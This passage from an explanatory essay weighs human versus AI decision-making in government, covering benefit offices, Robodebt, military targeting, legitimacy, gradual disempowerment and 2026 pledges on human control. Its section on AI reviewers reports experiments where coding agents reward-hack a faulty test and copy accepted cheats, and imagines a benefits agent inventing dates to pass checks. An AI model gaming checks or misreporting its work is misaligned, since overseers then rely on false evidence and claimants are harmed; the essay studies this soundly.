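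Even so, many people didn't choose the fastest route. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reported in September 2026 that the online route could produce an offer within a month. The other route, run by a foundation where parents first tell their story, took about three months, and four in five victims preferred it. They may have wanted someone to listen, or may no longer have trusted a government website. The foundation was handling about 300 cases a month and needed to reach at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. Hiring more people would speed up the route these parents prefer.

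A different argument, from competition, holds that a rival who decides faster will win, so an organisation that waits for human approval will lose. Military targeting is the hardest case. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the American general Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who told senators in 2020 that commanders should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance".

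The argument for speed is strongest when a defender has only seconds. A missile 30 kilometres away, travelling a kilometre a second, arrives in 30 seconds, and an officer who spends 20 of them reading a screen may lose the ship. The argument is much weaker when staff are choosing a building to strike tomorrow, because they have time to check who is inside. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop terms such as "human in the loop" for targeting and require meaningful human control, established at several stages of a system's development and use. Such control could limit in advance what a fast defensive system may fire at, while leaving slower decisions to people.

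If two rivals both give up human review to act ten seconds sooner, neither gains an advantage and both make more mistakes. They would do better to agree on a limit, but each would need to verify that the other was keeping to it, and an inspector can't easily tell whether software waits for a person.

A benefits office has no rival in this sense. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh expect other governments to feel pressure to copy the UAE, but faster decisions in Dubai don't make the warehouse worker's wait any longer. The nearest civilian equivalent is organised fraud. If a gang used AI to file 5,000 false claims overnight, the office would have to react before the payments went out. It could let the system hold suspicious payments for two days while officials looked at them. The system could then act quickly enough without having the power to refuse anyone.

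### Designs that ration human attention

The office can review some decisions rather than all or none, and spend its officials' time where it does the most good. The table uses ten minutes for an ordinary review, 20 for a full reading and two hours for an appeal.

| Design | Officials needed | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials review every decision | 100 | Awards arrive late, and reviewers spoil some of them |
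| The system grants, officials review refusals | 20 | Wrongful awards go out unchecked |
| Officials read a random 5% of refusals | 2 | Other people bear the cost of a fault until the office finds it |
| Officials hear appeals, and one refused claimant in ten appeals | 24 | People who don't appeal get no help |

Granting claims automatically and leaving refusals to officials fits the earlier calculation best, because it gives people their money quickly and has officials make the decisions where a mistake does the most harm. But if 3% of awards are wrong, the system pays 24,000 people who don't qualify, and an office that later demands the money back could repeat some of the harm of Robodebt. The office should therefore decide before launch who bears the cost of its mistakes. One fair rule would be to stop the payments but not reclaim money from anyone who gave accurate information.

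Delaying an irreversible step works particularly well for debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to. Waiting three months to collect £1,000 costs the government about £10 at 4% interest. Delay is more expensive when the office wants to stop a weekly payment. If everyone gets two extra weeks at £100 a week and 3% of the stops are wrong, then for each person the delay protects, the office spends about £6,500 on people who don't qualify. Having officials review the stops would cost about £1,630 for each error they correct, on the same assumptions as before.

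Delay also doesn't help people who never open the letter. Under Robodebt, people who didn't reply could be given a debt. An office could have staff phone anyone who doesn't reply, and send only as many notices as they can follow up. If 60% of people don't reply and each call takes 20 minutes, 20 officials can follow up about 3,500 notices a week. This approach would have made Robodebt much slower and put the department in contact with the people it was accusing.

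Sampling limits how many people a fault affects. If officials read a random 1% of refusals, they have about a 95% chance of having seen at least one example by the time a fault has affected 300 people. Reading 5% cuts that number to about 60. This holds for common and rare faults alike, because a rare fault takes longer to find but harms fewer people each week. The calculation assumes that the official recognises the fault and the office acts at once. Robodebt continued even though newspapers were reporting its errors. An office should therefore set a stopping rule in advance, for example that refusals on income grounds halt if more than 5% of a month's sample are wrong, and give someone outside the department the power to enforce it.

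Leaving human review until someone appeals saves less staff time than it appears to. If one refused claimant in ten appeals, the hearings take more staff time than a ten-minute review of every refusal would. Appeals are still necessary because reviewers miss errors, and each successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects other people. The commission recommended that officials identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish important ones.

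### When AI systems check other AI systems

AI reviewers could in principle avoid this rationing, since software can read all 200,000 refusals in a day. But the agents doing the work may learn from the mistakes the reviewer finds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited workarounds and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

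Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% then cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents how acceptance worked could be enough to start the cheating. Among single agents with no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the instructions left that sentence out, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

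In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

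The results depend heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often agents handling benefit claims would start cheating on their own.

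The benefits office could still run into the same problem. Suppose its software rejects any file without a date for the doctor's report, and an agent invents a date to get a file through. If other agents can read that file as an example of completed work, they may start inventing dates too, leaving thousands of claims with false evidence that looks complete. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The office could also keep rejected files out of the agents' shared record, though nobody has tested whether that stops the spread. Officials should read a random sample of the work the AI reviewer accepted, because agents most often copy the cheats that get through.

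### The figures an agency needs before it chooses

The department behind Robodebt launched the scheme nationally without properly evaluating its pilot. The royal commission into the scheme recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind the savings they expect from such schemes, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

| | What to measure | How it affects the choice |
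|---|---|---|
| Delay | Days from claim to first payment, for the typical claimant and the slowest tenth, and what a week's wait costs them | Long waits for awards favour automatic grants |
| Error | Wrongful awards and wrongful refusals, counted separately, for officials alone, the system alone and both together | Frequent wrongful refusals favour human review, if reviewers catch enough of them |
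| Reversal | The share of decisions overturned and why, the days until the person gets her money, and the days from the first warning to a halt | Faults with a common cause favour sampling, and slow repayment favours waiting before acting |

Independent experts should estimate the error rates by re-deciding a random sample of files from the original evidence. After each successful appeal, the agency should also record how many other people it found with the same problem. If it usually finds none, either its errors are isolated or nobody is checking for other cases.

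Rules about data can't make a government act on what it learns. Services Australia says the Australian government has accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. However, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper causes of schemes like Robodebt.

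Small differences in the figures can change whether review is worth the cost. If 3% of refusals are wrong, reviewing refusals is worthwhile once a wrongful one does about £1,630 of harm. If only 0.5% are wrong and reviewers are no better at catching them, the threshold rises to about £10,000. The Dutch government's minimum payment of €30,000 suggests that the harm can exceed even the higher threshold, although most of the families who received it had suffered far more than a single refused claim.

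## Whether it matters who decides

Suppose the benefits office's officials and its AI system each decide 3% of claims wrongly, and their mistakes are equally harmful. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer the officials, and the system is faster and cheaper. Someone who still objects to automation must care about something other than correct results, perhaps how the state treats the warehouse worker while it judges her claim, or how much power citizens keep over a state that needs fewer and fewer of them to run it.

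### Whether citizens can follow the decision

The philosopher John Danaher calls government by algorithm "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argued that it can work well and still lack legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that bind people. In his view, people must be able to take part in a procedure that coerces them and understand it well enough to object. The most accurate system may combine hundreds of details in a way that nobody can follow, so an office that adopts it could lose legitimacy even if its decisions become more accurate.

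But few citizens can follow the statistics behind a new medicine's approval, and hardly anyone calls the approval illegitimate for that reason. Citizens rely on independent scientists to check it. Danaher's requirement is more plausible if a tribunal or an outside expert can follow the decision on the worker's behalf. By that standard, a program that applies fixed, published rules may do better than an official's hunch. A language model could also give the worker fuller reasons than a busy official would, though the office would have to test whether those reasons had produced the refusal. The argument is therefore strong against systems that nobody can inspect, but much weaker against automation in general.

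*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties the legitimacy of American agencies to legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review, and treats these as basic requirements alongside accuracy. An agency could probably meet all five without having an official approve every claim.

### Being judged by a person

Some people would object to an automated decision even if they fully understood it. They think the state owes the warehouse worker the attention of a person who can imagine losing a job and has to respond to what she says. Such a hearing recognizes her as someone whose account matters. Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* similarly defends human dignity against systems that could reduce people to profiles, scores and predictions.

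In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to the same kind of judgment themselves. An official who refuses someone an incapacity benefit may later need to claim it herself, which an AI system never will.

Recognition is a better argument for giving claimants a hearing than for requiring an official to approve each decision. An official who clicks "approve" without contacting the worker gives her no more recognition than the system would. Phoning her before the refusal would give her more, even if the system had done all the calculations. But some claimants who are ashamed of needing money might prefer a form to a stranger's questions.

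Defenders of automation reply that government offices were opaque and impersonal long before they used AI. A century ago, the sociologist Max Weber wrote that bureaucracies decide cases "without regard for persons", a practice that also stops officials from favouring their friends. The warehouse worker has never met the official who handles her file, and she learns equally little from "income above limit" whether an official or an AI system wrote it.

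This is a fair answer to anyone who compares a real AI system with an ideal official. But automation can still take something away, because a tribunal can question an official whom claimants never see, and a manager can tell her to start phoning them. Claimants lose a lot if they used to have a named caseworker who returned their calls, but very little if they only ever got form letters.

### What people choose before they know the result

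Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people care who decides even when they know how often a system is wrong. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather face. The researchers independently varied the decision-maker, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected and four other features. No hiring decision had been made yet, so disappointment with the result couldn't affect the answers.

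| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that job seekers chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
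| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Outsiders audit the system for bias | 6.8 |

If people valued an appeal only as a way to correct mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. Of 1,000 qualified applicants, 300 would have good reason to appeal at the highest error rate and 100 at the lowest. But the effect of offering an appeal hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a shift of more than three percentage points. They found no evidence that the value of human involvement rises with the error rate, but couldn't show that it stays constant either.

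Wang and colleagues think applicants value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it conveys standing and respect. Other explanations are possible, since every system in the study made mistakes and the descriptions didn't say how often appeals succeeded. Some job seekers may also have doubted that a human and an AI with the same stated error rate would treat them equally well. The researchers warn that the figures aren't exchange rates, so they don't show that applicants would accept 200 more wrongful rejections per 1,000 in return for a human decision.

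Studies of public decisions also suggest that people object to full automation. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to evaluate the fairness of legal decisions and found that full automation made the decisions seem less fair. They suggest that judges who work with AI may keep people's trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate but were more favourable when AI supported human decision-makers.

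People's answers also depend on what they compare AI with. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Thinking first about discrimination by human recruiters made people less worried about discrimination by AI, and thinking first about AI made them more critical of humans. People who are asked only whether AI should decide benefit claims may therefore be comparing it with an idealised official.

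### Winning, losing and accepting

Once people know the result of a decision, it can affect their view of the decision more than who made it. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute money among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, yet participants rated the decisions made by people more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and on their own ideas of fairness. The job seekers had the opposite preference, so the task also matters, since dividing a small sum by a rule leaves less to individual judgment than choosing whom to hire.

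An office could easily confuse the effect of who decides with the effect of the outcome. Suppose the system grants claims and officials handle every refusal, and claimants rate any award 8 out of 10 and any refusal 4, whoever decides. The system would score 8 and the officials 4. A minister could then announce that claimants prefer automation, although the decision-maker made no difference to the ratings. To measure the decision-maker's effect, the office would have to assign similar claims at random to the system or to officials, then compare automated awards with officials' awards and automated refusals with officials' refusals.

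Even a well-designed survey measures acceptance, not legitimacy. Many Australians accepted Robodebt's demands and paid, even though the scheme had no legal basis. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, a selective display raised trust in a result the researchers had fixed in advance. It is also hard to distinguish real human control from the appearance of it in a survey. Most people who read that "an official makes the final decision" would presumably approve of Ruth, who clears 200 files a day from an income total, as readily as of Nadia, who reads the bank statement.

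Public opinion still matters to a democratic government, which needs a good reason to impose a procedure that most people reject. But a popular procedure can be illegitimate, and an office misleads people if it gains their acceptance by appointing a human who reviews decisions in name only.

### How automation could weaken citizens' hold on the state

So far the question has been what one claimant loses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what happens if AI replaces people across the whole of society, without any sudden takeover by machines. Their argument has six steps:

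1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because these institutions can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
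5. The losses spread. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, perhaps permanently.

States depend on citizens for taxes, staff and willing obedience to the law. Kulveit and colleagues compare a highly automated state to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its population. For example, one reason to pay the warehouse worker's rent while her back heals is that she will return to work and pay tax. If AI businesses supplied most of the government's revenue, that reason might weaken, though compassion and her vote would remain reasons to support her.

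Making the system more accurate would not answer this argument, because a system that never made a mistake would reduce the state's dependence on people just as much. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an automated state might at first look excellent, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to advise them, draft the laws and explain what the laws meant. The warehouse worker might get her money within a minute and still have almost no influence over the government that paid her.

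Kulveit and colleagues think people might fail to notice and stop this process, because the pressures behind it reinforce one another, and governments or companies that keep people in charge could lose out to rivals that don't. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument underrates collective action. Jedlička points out that the feedback in this and similar scenarios always makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. People form movements, governments change course, and countries adopt a technology at different speeds. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. This is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička also expects that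 the mere prospect of advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Opposition works if it comes while people can still withhold something, such as their labour, taxes or votes. But it can be slow even where people have courts, newspapers and an opposition party, as it was with Robodebt.

Another reply is that states already support people whose work they don't need. A claimant who will never work again can still get an incapacity benefit, because voters support it and the law entitles her to it. Norway was an established democracy before its oil boom and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that oil replaced some of Norway's taxes but not its civil servants, police officers or soldiers, and that AI might eventually replace all of them.

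The argument relies on historical comparisons and plausible incentives, and nobody has measured the effect in a government that automated its offices. Because one office changes the balance very little, the argument is a weak reason for the benefits office to keep officials on routine awards, but a better reason for a government to track how much it has automated overall. Each department could report every year which of its services would keep running if all its staff stayed at home for a month.

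### Officials who refuse

Human staff can also refuse an unlawful order. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and these people can refuse. AI systems that stay under the government's control don't build their own power bases or defy it out of conviction, which makes them attractive to a government that wants more control.

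Officials' ability to refuse orders is an important safeguard, partly because so many of them have to cooperate. Suppose a minister secretly orders a benefits office to refuse every claim from one ethnic group, and 300 officials would have to carry out the order. If each has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is about 95%. If five engineers could carry out the order by changing an automated system, the chance falls to about 5% on the same assumptions.

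Officials don't decide independently, however, and most people obey. Objections don't always achieve anything either. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Australia, warned the head of her department about Robodebt's wrong debts in 2017. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards parents and should compensate them. Both schemes went on harming people. Officials can also refuse to do what the law requires, as Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, did in 2015 when she denied marriage licences to same-sex couples.

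AI systems can also refuse instructions. Developers already train language models to turn down some harmful requests, and a benefits system could reject any instruction to use ethnicity. But whoever controls the system may be able to retrain it, replace it or remove the check. That one change would affect every claim at once, whereas a minister can't change the consciences of 300 people in a single step.

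A government can keep some of this protection without having people approve each claim. It could require officials in two separate bodies to sign any change to the rules for refusals, publish the change before it takes effect, and protect engineers who report an unlawful instruction. It should be slowest to automate the police and the army, where a refusal can save lives and a later appeal may be useless.

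### What governments promised in November 2026

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, during Britain's presidency. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

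- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham's immediate concern was AI that builds better AI without human involvement, rather than benefit claims. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development.

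The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

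China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump differed from Xi on regulation that same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work.

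A year earlier, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the G20 that "ultimate responsibility" for decisions must always remain with human beings, according to The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

| Commitment | What it asks of people | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham's first guardrail | To notice faults and step in | Whether anyone looks at individual decisions |
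| Bessent's account of the US-China agreement | To be involved before a major military operation | What counts as "major", and what the person must know |
| Xi's statement | To keep AI as a whole under control | Who controls it, and how |
| Modi's principle | To take responsibility for decisions | Whether the responsible person can change anything |

Burnham's guardrail describes human oversight of a system, and a human on the loop could satisfy it. In tracking and tracing theory, "does what people want" is close to tracking, and Modi's principle is close to tracing.

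Bessent's version puts a human in the loop only at the start of major operations, which is weaker than Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. A commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute would arguably comply with Bessent's version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

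None of the four commitments on its own requires control that is informed, effective and traceable to someone who can answer for the result. They also don't address the fear that states will stop needing their citizens. A president who personally commanded an automated police force would keep AI under human control, but no officer would be left who could refuse an order. Burnham came closest to addressing this problem when he said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, but his first guardrail, as originally worded, is that AI "does what we want", with no definition of "we".
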